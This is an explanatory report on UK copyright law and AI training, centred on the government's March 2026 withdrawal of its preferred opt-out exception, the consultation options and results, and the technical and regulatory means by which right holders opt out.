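# The UK government's withdrawal of its preferred opt-out copyright exception for AI training (March 2026)

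## How UK copyright law applies to AI training, and the four options for changing it

On 18 March 2026 the UK government dropped its preferred plan for copyright and artificial intelligence, which it had put out to consultation in December 2024. The plan would have let AI developers copy works to train their models without asking permission, unless the right holder (the person or company that owns the copyright) had opted out. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, told Parliament in a written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The government did not replace the plan. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, it promised to gather more evidence. The law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *TDM and training AI models* (2026) that the report neither changes the law nor settles whether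 training on copyright works infringes copyright. The existing rules therefore still apply, although ministers had said in the consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the status quo "cannot continue".

### What copyright protects, and where

Copyright protects the expression in a work but not the facts. In the UK government's example of a news article, copyright covers the journalist's choice of words, but a rival can report the same facts in other words without infringing. This distinction is central to much of the argument over AI, because a model may learn mostly facts and habits of language from an article, and nobody owns those. However, the statute restricts copying, and software must have a copy of the article to analyse it, whereas a person can read and remember it without making one.

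That statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA). Section 16 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do certain things "in the United Kingdom", including copying the work and communicating it to the public, which covers putting it online. Doing any of these things with the whole work or "any substantial part" of it without a licence infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Section 17 defines copying widely, to include reproducing a work in any material form, storing it electronically, and making copies that are "transient or are incidental to some other use of the work". A file on a server is therefore a copy, as is a version held in a computer's memory for a fraction of a second. The purpose of a copy matters only in deciding whether an exception applies.

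One item can also carry several rights held by different owners. A recorded song involves the composer, the lyricist, the producer of the recording and the performers, and a news page may combine a reporter's text with an agency's photograph. A developer seeking permission may need it from all of them.

UK copyright law restricts only copying done in the United Kingdom. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy governs that copy. If a company copies a British newspaper's articles onto servers in the United States, the newspaper has to rely on American law. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) outside the UK, usually in the United States. UK law therefore most affects firms too small to move their training abroad. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High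 Court ruled on whether UK law can also apply to a model trained abroad once someone brings it into the country, but that ruling was under appeal when the government reported.

### One article, from website to chatbot

Take a newspaper article on an open website, and assume that every step happens in the UK and that nobody has a licence.

A crawler, a program that moves from page to page and downloads what it finds, makes the first copy. The crawler often belongs to a third party rather than the AI developer. Common Crawl, for example, scrapes websites on a vast scale and hosts the pages for others to use. The LAION image datasets contain links to images and descriptions of them, but not the images themselves. Downloading the article to build a dataset is copying under section 17. Offering the dataset to the public may also infringe the separate right of communication to the public. If the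 dataset contains only links, whether it infringes that right depends on whether the links open the work to a "new public" that could not otherwise have reached it.

A developer who wants the dataset then downloads it, which puts another copy on the developer's own machines. During pre-processing, the developer removes duplicates, harmful material and poor-quality text, then tokenises the rest by splitting it into words or parts of words and giving each a number. Changing a copy's format does not take it outside section 17, which on the government's reading depends on whether the creative expression survives. People still disagree about whether it survives in images, which developers often compress into a "latent space" of shapes and textures. There seems to be less doubt about a news article, since the tokens still record its words in order.

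In pre-training, the model receives part of a sentence and predicts the next or missing word, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) according to how accurate the prediction was. Running the article through this process may create further copies, even if only briefly. There is much more disagreement about whether the finished model contains a copy. Each item shifts the weights only a little, and Google told the consultation that generative models are "not databases or information retrieval systems" but networks of learned relationships. If so, the finished model may contain nothing that copyright covers.

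Models do sometimes memorise training text, though. In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics in a model's output were evidence that the model had memorised them. The Publishers Association told the UK government that a model had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel verbatim. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. A court report that ran once in a local paper probably leaves no recoverable trace, but an agency story that hundreds of sites reprinted is more likely to leave one, at least if de-duplication missed some of the versions.

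Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, repeats the whole sequence. The developer acquires, stores and prepares new material, runs it through the model, and needs permission again at each point where a copy is made. UK law matters more here because British firms often adapt foundation models from abroad for uses such as legal research or medical diagnosis, and the government thinks these firms are less able to do the work in another country. Specialist material is also less likely to be on the open web, which gives its owners a better chance of selling a licence.

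Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs no further training. When a user asks a chatbot about yesterday's news, for example, the system searches an outside source, finds an article and writes an answer from it. If the system downloads the article in the UK, section 17 applies again. An implied licence covers some copying of this sort. For example, a person who emails a company presumably accepts that the company will store and search the email. It is hard to infer the same consent from newspapers. The UK government said in 2024 that over half of news publishers were already blocking the main AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

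Finally, the chatbot's answer may infringe copyright if it reproduces a substantial part of the article without a licence. Both the company that runs the service and the user who asked for the text may be liable. If the answer gives only the facts, in new words, it has the same legal position as the rival journalist's story. But that does not excuse earlier unlicensed copying, so a developer can face a claim over training even if its chatbot never repeats a sentence from the article.

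### The two exceptions that developers cite

Some developers argue that UK law already permits this copying under two exceptions, which have many conditions. Right holders reject this argument.

Section 28A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, in force since October 2003, covers temporary copies. Its ordinary use is to let browsers cache pages and screens display them. A temporary copy qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

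- it is transient or incidental;
- it is an integral and essential part of a technological process;
- its sole purpose is to enable either an intermediary's transmission of the work in a network between third parties, or a lawful use of the work;
- it has no independent economic significance.

The copies that pass through memory during pre-training might meet the first two conditions, but the stored dataset seems much less likely to. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) describes a typical mining project as one that downloads works, formats and analyses them, builds new datasets and stores the source data for verification. Data kept for verification is not transient. Developers also pay for some training datasets, which makes it harder to argue that the copies have no independent economic significance. Section 28A excludes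 computer programs and databases, so it cannot cover copies of the software code used to train language models. In 2024 the UK government said only that the position was unclear, noting that the exception came from a 2001 EU law, written when generative AI was far less developed.

Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, added in 2014, covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of content to find patterns. In the UK debate, TDM includes AI training. The section allows a person with lawful access to a work, for instance through an open website or a subscription, to copy it for "computational analysis". The sole purpose must be non-commercial research, and the copy must carry a sufficient acknowledgement unless that is impossible. Contract terms that forbid this copying are unenforceable.

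Under the exception, the researcher may not pass the copy to anyone else or use it for any other purpose without the owner's authorisation. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for researchers, says the exception excludes any "directly or indirectly profit-making purpose". The law firm Bristows, in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), calls the exception "very narrowly circumscribed". A university team could mine ten years of newspapers to study political language, but it could not give the collection to a company.

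RELX, a journal publisher, asked the UK government for guidance that if a team trains a model under section 29A and then founds a company to sell it, selling the model would require licences from the original copyright owners. Section 29A restricts what people do with copies made under it but does not mention models trained on those copies, so whether a licence is needed may depend on the old dispute over whether a model contains copies at all.

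### The 2022 plan and the four options of 2024

Ministers had tried to widen section 29A once before. The government opened a consultation in October 2021 (UK government, 2021) and published its response on 28 June 2022. In a press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, it said that anyone with lawful access to a work should be able to mine it "without further permission from the copyright owner". The exception would have covered commercial use and offered no opt-out. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, write that the government scrapped the plan in 2023 after a "forceful backlash" from the creative industries, and that an attempt to broker a code of practice between the creative and AI industries also failed.

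The December 2024 consultation was the next attempt. The UK government set three objectives for any reform:

- control: right holders should have control over the use of their content by AI models, and be able to license it and seek payment for it;
- access: AI developers should have an easy and lawful way to train their models on online material in bulk, without infringing copyright;
- transparency: the rules should be clear to those who use them, and people should know more about what goes into AI models and what comes out.

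Control and access pull against each other. The easier it is for a developer to use a work without asking, the less say its owner has. The government then offered four options, numbered from zero:

- Option 0, no change. The existing law would stay in force.
- Option 1, "strengthen copyright requiring licensing in all cases". Developers could train models on copyright works in the UK only with an express licence, and firms providing services in the UK could not get round this by training in other countries.
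- Option 2, "a broad data mining exception". Developers could mine copyright works without permission for any purpose, including commercial ones, with few or no restrictions.
- Option 3, "a data mining exception which allows right holders to reserve their rights", with supporting measures on transparency. Developers could train on works to which they had lawful access, but only where the right holder had not expressly reserved those rights.

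The government found fault with the first three options. Option 0 would prolong the uncertainty and meet none of the objectives. Ministers doubted that waiting for the courts would bring certainty in time "or, potentially, at all". Option 0 is also the UK's current position by default. Option 1 would give right holders more control but could drive AI development elsewhere and keep some of the most capable models out of the UK. Option 2 would take control away from right holders and might be hard to reconcile with international law. Copyright treaties permit exceptions only in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests.

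That left option 3, under which a developer could have crawled the newspaper article, stored it and trained a commercial model on it without a licence, unless the publisher had reserved its rights in an agreed machine-readable form. If the publisher had done so, the exception would not have applied and the developer would have had to negotiate. A reservation by any one of a work's right holders would have been enough. The exception would have covered only the making of copies, so a chatbot that reproduced the article for its users could still have infringed copyright. Ministers also undertook not to introduce the exception without robust transparency measures and an easy way for right holders to reserve their rights.

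However, the same article may appear on another site without a reservation. The UK government thought it "may be desirable" for a reservation on one copy to cover other copies of the work too, which would require developers to watch for the work wherever it appeared. It had not worked out a rule for this and asked about it in the consultation.

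## What the government decided on 18 March 2026, and what it has done since

The government had been backing away from option 3, the exception with an opt-out, for about ten months before Kendall dropped it. Peter Kyle was Technology Secretary when the consultation closed in February 2025. By May, people close to Kyle were describing the opt-out as one of several possibilities, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Kendall replaced Kyle that September and inherited both the unpopular plan and a legal requirement, already passed by Parliament, for the government to report on the subject. A progress update was due on 18 December 2025 and a full report on 18 March 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer by Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in her department.

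Kendall met the first deadline on 15 December with a written statement to the UK Parliament, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025). Most of it described process. Officials had analysed more than 11,500 consultation responses one by one. Ministers had held round tables with the creative and AI industries, met groups of MPs and peers, and set up four technical working groups, on control and technical standards, information and transparency, licensing, and wider support for creatives. Kendall wrote that many countries were struggling with the issue, that there was "no clear consensus", and that it was important to take the time to get it right. She did not repeat or withdraw the preference for an opt-out.

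Kendall came closer to withdrawing the preferred option on 13 January 2026, when she and Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*AI and copyright*, 2026). Baroness Keeley, in the chair, asked whether they would follow Australia and rule out a broad new exception for text and data mining. Kendall declined to do so, saying that the government was having "a genuine reset moment" and was still consulting. But Nandy said "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model", and Kendall called it "probably the wrong approach". Both were admitting a mistake of method, which the government could correct by dropping its preference, without deciding whether the option was bad policy.

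Nandy also had doubts about the policy. She told the committee that ministers had no workable opt-out to propose, although she did not call the difficulties insurmountable. Oliver Ilott, the civil servant in charge of AI policy at the technology department, explained some of the difficulties. A complicated opt-out burdens people who work alone, but a very easy one might lead everyone to withdraw their material, and then the exception would achieve nothing. Crawlers also cannot tell when a writer's opt-out covers a quotation on someone else's page. If a blogger quotes a paragraph of a novel in a review, nothing in the page's code marks that paragraph as the novelist's.

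Kendall told the same session that "to govern is to choose, and that is what we intend to do". Nine weeks later she told Parliament that the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" the opt-out and that the government had listened, but she did not choose a replacement.

### What became of each option

In its March 2026 report, the UK government described option 3, the opt-out exception, as "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited opposition in the consultation, where 3% of respondents had supported the option, and continuing uncertainty about its effects. It did not rule the option out, so a later minister could return to it without reversing any decision that Kendall announced. Ministers had said in 2024 that they would introduce the exception only if they were confident that it would meet their objectives, and they repeated that condition in March.

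The government decided not to proceed with option 2, the broad exception without an opt-out. It proposed "not to take forward this option at this time", because of the creative industries' concerns and the unsettled position abroad. Computer Weekly reported that ministers had "formally ruled out" such an exception, which is stronger than the government's wording. The decision was still firmer than the one on option 3, which only stopped being the preferred option.

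Most respondents (81%) chose Option 1, licensing in all cases. It included two possible changes to the law, and the government made neither. One was to narrow the existing exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research. The government did not think these exceptions significantly hindered licensing, and it worried that narrowing them would harm researchers and technology firms that rely on them for work unrelated to AI. The other was to require models trained abroad to comply with UK copyright law before anyone could offer them in the UK. The government decided not to do this "at this time". It still feared that some developers would keep their models out of the UK, and added that British start-ups building on those models would suffer. The High Court's reading of the law in Getty Images v Stability AI would therefore continue to apply, subject to the appeal.

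The outcome still gave many supporters of option 1 part of what they wanted, which was to keep the present law and add a duty on AI developers to disclose their training material. The present law stays, at least for now. On disclosure, the government offered to work with industry on best practice, which might inform later legislation.

That leaves option 0, no change, which is in force by default, although ministers did not adopt it. The March report says only that "in the absence of any new legislation, the status quo will continue", and that ministers will monitor its effects. If ministers had adopted option 0, they would have been telling developers not to expect an exception. Because the government has no preferred option, a company deciding whether to buy a licence today could still see an exception introduced later.

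Any future exception would most likely be a narrower one that was not among the four options. The UK government called a "focused exception" the most popular alternative in the consultation and described two versions. One would allow data mining for science and research. The other would cover uses in the public interest, such as AI tools that analyse online content to detect harmful material. Both would apply only to works that the user had accessed lawfully, and ministers suggested making clear that this excludes pirated copies. They could also draft the research version so that nobody could use it to copy songs for a model that generates competing music. The government committed to none of this and said it would need more evidence to judge the effects. It was less favourable towards a broad exception combined with compulsory payment, which India is considering, because it would be hard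 to find a rate that all sides thought fair.

In March, the government proposed only one change to copyright law, which was to end protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. This proposal is outside the dispute over AI training.

### The government's reasons for waiting

Ministers gave four reasons for not choosing an option: the two sides did not agree, the evidence was limited, foreign law was unsettled, and the licensing market was growing without help.

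Lack of agreement is the weakest of these, since it is unlikely to end. Many right holders want no new exception at all, and several of the largest AI developers want one without an opt-out. Nandy told the Lords committee that a "broad consensus" was forming in the working groups, but she was describing agreement on roles, with industry striking licensing deals and building technical tools, and government setting rules on matters such as transparency. Two months later, the March report recorded no consensus on how to reward right holders fairly while giving developers access to good material.

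The argument from foreign law is much better. Suppose the UK had adopted a broad exception in March 2026. If American courts then rule that training on copyright works is fair use, the flexible US defence to infringement, developers can keep training in the United States, and the UK exception may change little. If American courts rule the opposite, developers might move their unlicensed training to the UK, and right holders could lose licensing income in both countries. The UK government described this second possibility in its assessment of option 2. A minister who legislates before the American courts rule does not know which will happen. The same is true of option 3, to a lesser degree, because European courts are still interpreting the EU exception on which the government modelled it.

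But this is a reason to wait before creating an exception, and only a weak reason to avoid ruling one out or to delay rules on disclosure. It also fits poorly with ministers' doubts in 2024 about waiting for the courts. The Getty judgment, the first in the UK on copyright and AI training, has eased those doubts only a little.

The government said that it did not know how far a change in copyright law would attract AI investment, or what that investment would be worth to the UK. Energy costs, computing capacity and support for new firms also influence where a company trains a model. The government was also unsure how copyright affects businesses that only use AI, particularly as autonomous agents spread. It said that the licensing market was growing, a trend ministers are relying on, but that companies publish too little about their deals for anyone to assess the market fully.

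### Whom the delay favours

People on both sides complained about the delay on the day of the announcement. Ed Newton-Rex, a commentator on AI and intellectual property, told Computer Weekly that the government was "simply declining to make a decision on AI and copyright yet". He argued that the market for training data would reach its potential only once ministers committed to existing copyright law. Antony Walker of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said that with competitors moving ahead "the UK cannot afford for this to remain unresolved". Mandy Hill, president of the Publishers Association, welcomed the withdrawal as a victory but noted that ministers had not ruled out unlicensed training. Jo Twist, head of the BPI, the record industry's trade body, asked ministers not to introduce any data mining exception later.

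Nandy had already conceded part of the complaint in January, when she told the Communications and Digital Committee that the lack of clarity had had "a really detrimental effect on both industries". She said technology companies and creatives in the working groups asked for clarity and certainty more than anything else.

Large AI companies are harmed least, however, because they train abroad and ministers have set aside the part of option 1 that would have applied to their models. A small British developer that cannot move its training overseas must buy licences, rely on the narrow existing exceptions, or risk being sued.

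The effect on right holders is mixed. Most of them wanted to keep the existing law, and it remains in force. However, the possibility of an exception gives developers a reason to delay buying licences, since material that costs money this year might be free in a few years. The Society of Authors told the consultation that the government's proposals were already harming the market in this way. Licensing has still grown, and the Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions. The market might have grown faster without the uncertainty, but the government has no good measure of that.

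Small right holders also benefit less from the present law than large ones. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual creators, said that large AI firms were hard to engage even when a representative body approached them. The Association of Independent Music reported that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent labels for licences. On balance, the delay seems to suit developers with data centres in America and right holders with legal departments more than British start-ups or freelance illustrators.

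### The work programme

In place of a decision, Kendall gave the UK Parliament a programme of work in four areas, only two of which had dates:

- Digital replicas, meaning realistic AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance: a consultation on the harms they cause, to open in summer 2026.
- Labelling of AI-generated content: a taskforce to propose best practice, with an interim report in autumn 2026.
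- Creator control and transparency: a review of the ways in which creators can control their works online, including best practice on input transparency (disclosure by AI developers of what content they used and how they obtained it). No date.
- Independent creatives: a working group on whether the government should help individuals and smaller organisations to license their work. No date.

Kendall also mentioned the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material, which had begun a pilot with a group of public institutions. Ruth Hannant, a senior official at the culture department, had described it to the Communications and Digital Committee in January as "a research undertaking". The 12-month pilot, with a review partway through, was to test whether AI companies would pay for data held by public bodies. Nandy said the National Archives, the British Library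 and the BBC had valuable collections that nobody was using.

None of the four areas covers whether the UK should have a new exception. The government promised in the March report to gather more evidence on that question, but Kendall's statement set no date for the work and named no group to do it. In the meantime, she offered AI firms mostly money, including £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to build new British AI businesses and £1 billion for public supercomputers that researchers in small and medium-sized companies could use for free. This may help with the cost of computing, but a start-up still needs permission for its training data.

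### After March: a new government and missed dates

The government's position changed little in the spring. On 15 May it responded to the Lords committee's March report on AI and copyright. According to the law firm Berry Smith's summary, *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the government had no current plans to amend copyright legislation.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and made Narayan the UK's first Cabinet-level minister for AI. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported that his brief left out intellectual property, although he had answered questions on AI and copyright in his previous job. Narayan attends Cabinet but holds the rank of minister of state. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him from the chair of the Commons science committee, lists his departments as the Cabinet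 Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In a letter to the chair of another committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and did not mention copyright. This is weak evidence that he is neglecting copyright, since he was answering a short enquiry about AI regulation.

The creative industries began pressing the new Prime Minister almost immediately. On 17 August Baroness Keeley, who had chaired the January hearing, published *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026) in Rolling Stone UK.

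The clearest account of the Burnham government's policy came ten days later, in a reply to Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. The petition asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, and had collected more than 10,000 signatures, enough to oblige the government to respond. The new business and science department said that all four areas of the March programme were continuing, and that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were "workable and support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy". In January Ian Murray, then a minister in the technology department, had mentioned only creators when he wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Copyright* (2026), that "we won't act unless that action works for creators". Very few of the changes now in dispute would satisfy both the creative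 industries and the AI sector, so the test set in August makes it more likely that the present law will last.

In its reply to Phelan, the government was also more cautious about disclosure than ministers had been in the winter. Nandy told the Lords committee in January that the government had committed to legislating for transparency and had "not yet heard a reason not to do that". By August the government was considering whether there was "an appropriate role for government", which might include a legal duty.

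The replicas consultation missed its summer date. On 1 September, a few days after a group of actors called for a law against voice cloning, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* that the government would hold a consultation.

On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Murray, by then minister for the creative industries in the culture department. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026), she first asked which part of government was now responsible for AI and copyright. Before July the technology and culture departments had led the work jointly. By October the AI minister was in the Cabinet Office, the business and science department was answering petitions on copyright, and Murray's department had said it would work with the others.

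She asked when the replicas consultation would open, what progress ministers had made in setting up the labelling taskforce, whether its interim report would still appear in the autumn, and when they would publish the review of creator control. She also asked how the government's AI strategy would reflect creators' interests and what the government was doing to support collective licensing, in which one body licenses works on behalf of many right holders. She requested answers by 30 October. Murray does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

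The replicas consultation also does not appear to have opened. On 30 November, Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported on an open letter from Equity, the actors' union. Its signatories, who also included Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen, were still asking ministers to create "personality rights" that would let people stop unauthorised AI deepfakes of themselves.

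## The case for an exception with an opt-out, and why it failed to win support

The case for the opt-out exception that Kendall dropped in March 2026 was stronger than its 3% support suggests. Technology companies told the UK government that much online material has no information about who owns it or how to contact them, so a developer who needs permission may not know whom to ask. The exception (Option 3) would have let developers use that material without searching for its owner, while owners who objected could still have refused or asked for payment.

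Data mining exceptions are meant to let software collect facts, which nobody owns, without infringing copyright through the copies it makes in the process. Option 3 would have covered only works to which the developer had lawful access, so a publisher could still have charged for access and set its subscription price with data mining in mind. The option also followed the EU's exception closely, so a firm could in principle have run one compliance system for both markets. The accompanying disclosure rules would have helped right holders find out whether developers were respecting their opt-outs.

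Several organisations with interests on both sides of the dispute found this persuasive. RELX, which publishes journals and also sells tools for analysing them, told the consultation that the option could "bridge the gap" between right holders and AI companies, "with the right safeguards". Adobe, which makes creative software, thought a broad exception would suit developers best but that ministers also had to address creators' concerns. The Law Society wanted clearer law and saw a well-defined exception with an opt-out as one way to get it. The IP Federation, which represents research-based industry, urged the government to legislate "without delay". Some members of techUK called the option the "minimum bar necessary" to keep the UK competitive.

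Google supported a modified version, with a separate exception for research, and said that existing tools such as robots.txt could give right holders a choice. Many other supporters wanted effective opt-out tools in place before the exception began. Ministers had not met that condition when Nandy gave evidence to the Lords committee in January 2026.

### What the consultation figures mean

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through the government's online survey and 1,410 by email. The first results, published in the UK government's December 2025 progress statement, covered only the online responses. For the March 2026 report, officials also recorded any preferences they could find in the emails, which changed the percentages.

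| Option | December 2025 (online survey only) | March 2026 (emails included) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | "very low" |

The two sets of figures imply that only about three in ten emails backed option 1, and about as many backed option 0. Many of the rest presumably stated no preference. This does not change the result much, because people in both groups generally wanted developers to ask permission.

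Template answers are a more obvious reason for caution, but they do not explain the outcome. Creative organisations and others circulated model letters and survey responses, and over 3,000 people sent in answers based on them, which officials counted separately. If all 3,000 chose option 1, excluding them would still leave option 1 with about 74% of the remaining answers and option 3 with about 4%.

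People also choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those who fear losing their income have more reason to do so than those who might later use a better chatbot. A response from techUK, which represents firms across its sector, counts the same as one from a single illustrator. The 81% is good evidence of broad and strongly felt opposition in the creative industries, but it is poor evidence of what the public thinks and has no bearing on whether an opt-out would work.

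Option 3, the compromise, had few committed supporters in either the creative industries or the technology sector. Most respondents from the creative industries wanted licensing in all cases. They thought the opt-out would be too hard to use, and many objected in principle to any rule that presumes consent. Most technology respondents favoured option 2 or option 3, but several developers of foundation models, including some of the largest AI companies, opposed option 3 because they expected an easy opt-out to leave them with too little to train on.

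### How a right holder opts out

Right holders now keep the right to refuse copying without taking any action, but under option 3 they would have had to opt out to keep it, at least for the copying that the exception covered. If a crawler misses an opt-out signal today, the owner can still sue over the copy. Under the exception, the owner of a work without a valid signal would have had no claim, so technical weaknesses in opt-out tools would have mattered much more than they do now.

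The most widely used tool is robots.txt, which lets a site name individual crawlers and list the pages each should avoid. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to let the search crawlers in, name each AI crawler it wants to keep out, and update the list as new ones appear. Some hosting platforms let sites do this with a tick box. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is working on a version that would let a site refuse a whole category of use, such as training. In March 2026 its working group had still not agreed how to treat retrieval-augmented generation. A newer standard, Really Simple Licensing, builds on robots.txt by letting a site state the terms on which developers may use its content.

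Other signals are attached to the work itself. A photographer can write a reservation into an image file's metadata, hidden text that records details such as the author's name. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which RELX supports, works for both sites and individual items, so a picture can have different permissions from the web page it appears on. Adobe promotes Content Credentials, which can attach a "do not train" tag to a file. Glaze and Nightshade work more as defences than as signals, changing an image slightly so that a model has trouble learning the artist's style from it.

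With a registry, the right holder lists a work in a database, and developers check their datasets against it. Some AI firms and dataset owners already accept opt-outs this way, and the European Commission has commissioned a study of whether a central registry is feasible. A registry can identify works that are already in a dataset and have lost their metadata, but it needs funding and works only if developers consult it.

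### One photograph on four websites

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street and posts it on her website, where robots.txt disallows all AI crawlers. She also licenses it to a local newspaper. A reader saves the newspaper's copy and uploads it to social media, and a blogger uses a screenshot of the picture in a post about flood defences.

The photographer's robots.txt file applies only to her own domain. A crawler that obeys it will skip her site but download the same picture from the newspaper's site if the newspaper admits AI crawlers. It may then find two more copies elsewhere. Although she took reasonable care to opt out, three of the four copies are still available.

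A tag inside the file offers somewhat more protection. It protects the newspaper's copy if the paper's publishing software preserves metadata. It probably does not survive the upload to social media, since platforms often strip metadata. The blogger's screenshot is a new file without the tag. The Association of Photographers told the consultation that such metadata "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable at a later date".

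Only a registry that matches the image itself could find all four copies. The music industry has such technology for recordings. According to the BPI, the developers of Stable Audio Open, an AI model that generates sound, used automatic recognition to remove copyright music from a dataset before training. This approach also shifts work from creators to developers, as many right holders want. It is presumably easier for record labels with well-organised catalogues than for freelancers with decades of unsorted pictures. The Creators' Rights Alliance said an individual would find it "impossible" to opt out large volumes of works.

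The law could give the photographer more protection than the technology does, by making one reservation cover every copy of a work. The UK government had suggested this in 2024, and right holders wanted it. The Alliance for IP said a reservation must apply "irrespective of when, where and how" someone might copy the work. However, a developer who downloaded the blogger's screenshot, which carries no signal, would then infringe copyright without any practical way of knowing. Developers wanted a signal to count only if it appears at the place where they collect the data. That would give them certainty, but the photographer would control the use of her work on only one website in four.

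This is the most serious problem with option 3, which offered certainty to developers and control to right holders, because it is hard to provide both for works that circulate widely. The lawful access condition helps a little, since it might exclude the blogger's unauthorised copy as pirated material, but a crawler cannot distinguish a pirated photograph from a licensed one using the page alone.

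### Late opt-outs, joint owners and disobedient crawlers

Timing raises a similar conflict. By the time the photographer reserves her rights, a developer may have already copied the picture. If her reservation applied to later training runs, developers would have to recheck old datasets before training each new model. OpenAI warned of "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining", and Knowledge Rights 21, which speaks for researchers and innovators, objected that people would have to license again what they had already obtained lawfully. A rule that counted only reservations made before copying would be simpler, but it would favour the developers that collected most before rights holders knew about opting out. Under either rule, a late reservation would be unlikely to affect models already trained. Google told the UK's competition regulator in 2026 that it could not feasibly remove publishers'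 content from models already fine-tuned on it.

Works with several owners are also a problem. The government had proposed to let any one owner opt out for all, but respondents still found the position unclear. If a songwriter enters a song in a registry but the record label does not tag the recording, a developer who reads only the recording's metadata will conclude that the exception applies. The British Copyright Council said that any single standard is difficult to apply to works with several layers of rights, such as sound recordings and films.

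These difficulties all arise even with honest developers. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, and the News Media Association told the consultation that some AI developers get round it by disguising their crawlers as reputable ones or as human readers, switching internet addresses and evading bot-detection tests. Site owners can respond by blocking crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default from the sites it hosts and lets owners choose which to admit and for what purpose. This stops some crawlers that would ignore robots.txt, but presumably not those that pass for human readers.

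The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 already penalises people who break "effective technological measures" or remove rights information. Right holders' groups wanted the same protection for opt-out signals, including criminal penalties. Under option 3, if a developer ignored a valid reservation, the exception would not have applied and the developer's copying would have been ordinary copyright infringement. But the owner would still have had to discover the copying, and a crawler that disguises its identity leaves little evidence.

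Cloudflare's data for 2025, which the UK government cited in its March report, showed a fifteenfold rise in AI crawling over the year. Robots.txt files also fully disallowed AI crawlers more often than any other kind. Together with the government's earlier finding that over half of news publishers were blocking the main AI crawlers, this is decent evidence that organisations with web teams use opt-outs when they have them, but it doesn't show that crawlers comply. The claim that they often don't rests largely on complaints from interested parties such as the News Media Association, which give no rate of non-compliance.

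### Opting out of Google's AI without leaving its search results

Publishers may lose too much by opting out, even if the opt-out works perfectly. Google's search crawler collects pages for ordinary search results and also for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on the results page, and AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of search. A publisher that blocked the crawler to avoid the summaries would also lose its place in ordinary search results. Google did offer a separate control, Google-Extended, but it covered products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant.

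The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, took this up under its powers over dominant digital firms rather than under copyright law. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allowed it to set rules for the company's conduct. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must:

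- let publishers withhold content that it gathers for search from AI training, including fine-tuning, and from grounding, which means using the content to inform an AI answer;
- offer the choice for directories and single pages within search, and not only for whole sites;
- leave the ranking and display of a publisher's ordinary search results unchanged when the publisher opts out;
- attribute content clearly in AI answers, and give publishers figures on how users engage with it there.

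The CMA called the opt-out from search AI features a world first. Its January proposal for those features did not cover fine-tuning, but the regulator added it after publishers warned that Google could otherwise respond to an opt-out by fine-tuning its models on the articles instead of looking them up. Right holders gave the decision a guarded welcome, to judge by the title of the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*.

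The rules have gaps. Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still use the site's articles if they are in an open-source dataset. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use such datasets, but many publishers replied that the legality of some of them is in dispute. Google also does not have to remove content that it added to its models before the publisher opted out.

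The BBC, the Guardian's owner and others had asked for a stronger remedy that would make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then have blocked the AI crawler themselves and seen what each one collected. The regulator considered this about as effective as the controls but less proportionate. It also pointed out that someone would still need to check what Google did with the content inside its own systems. That seems right, and it applies to every opt-out in this dispute, because website owners cannot observe what happens to their content after a crawler collects it.

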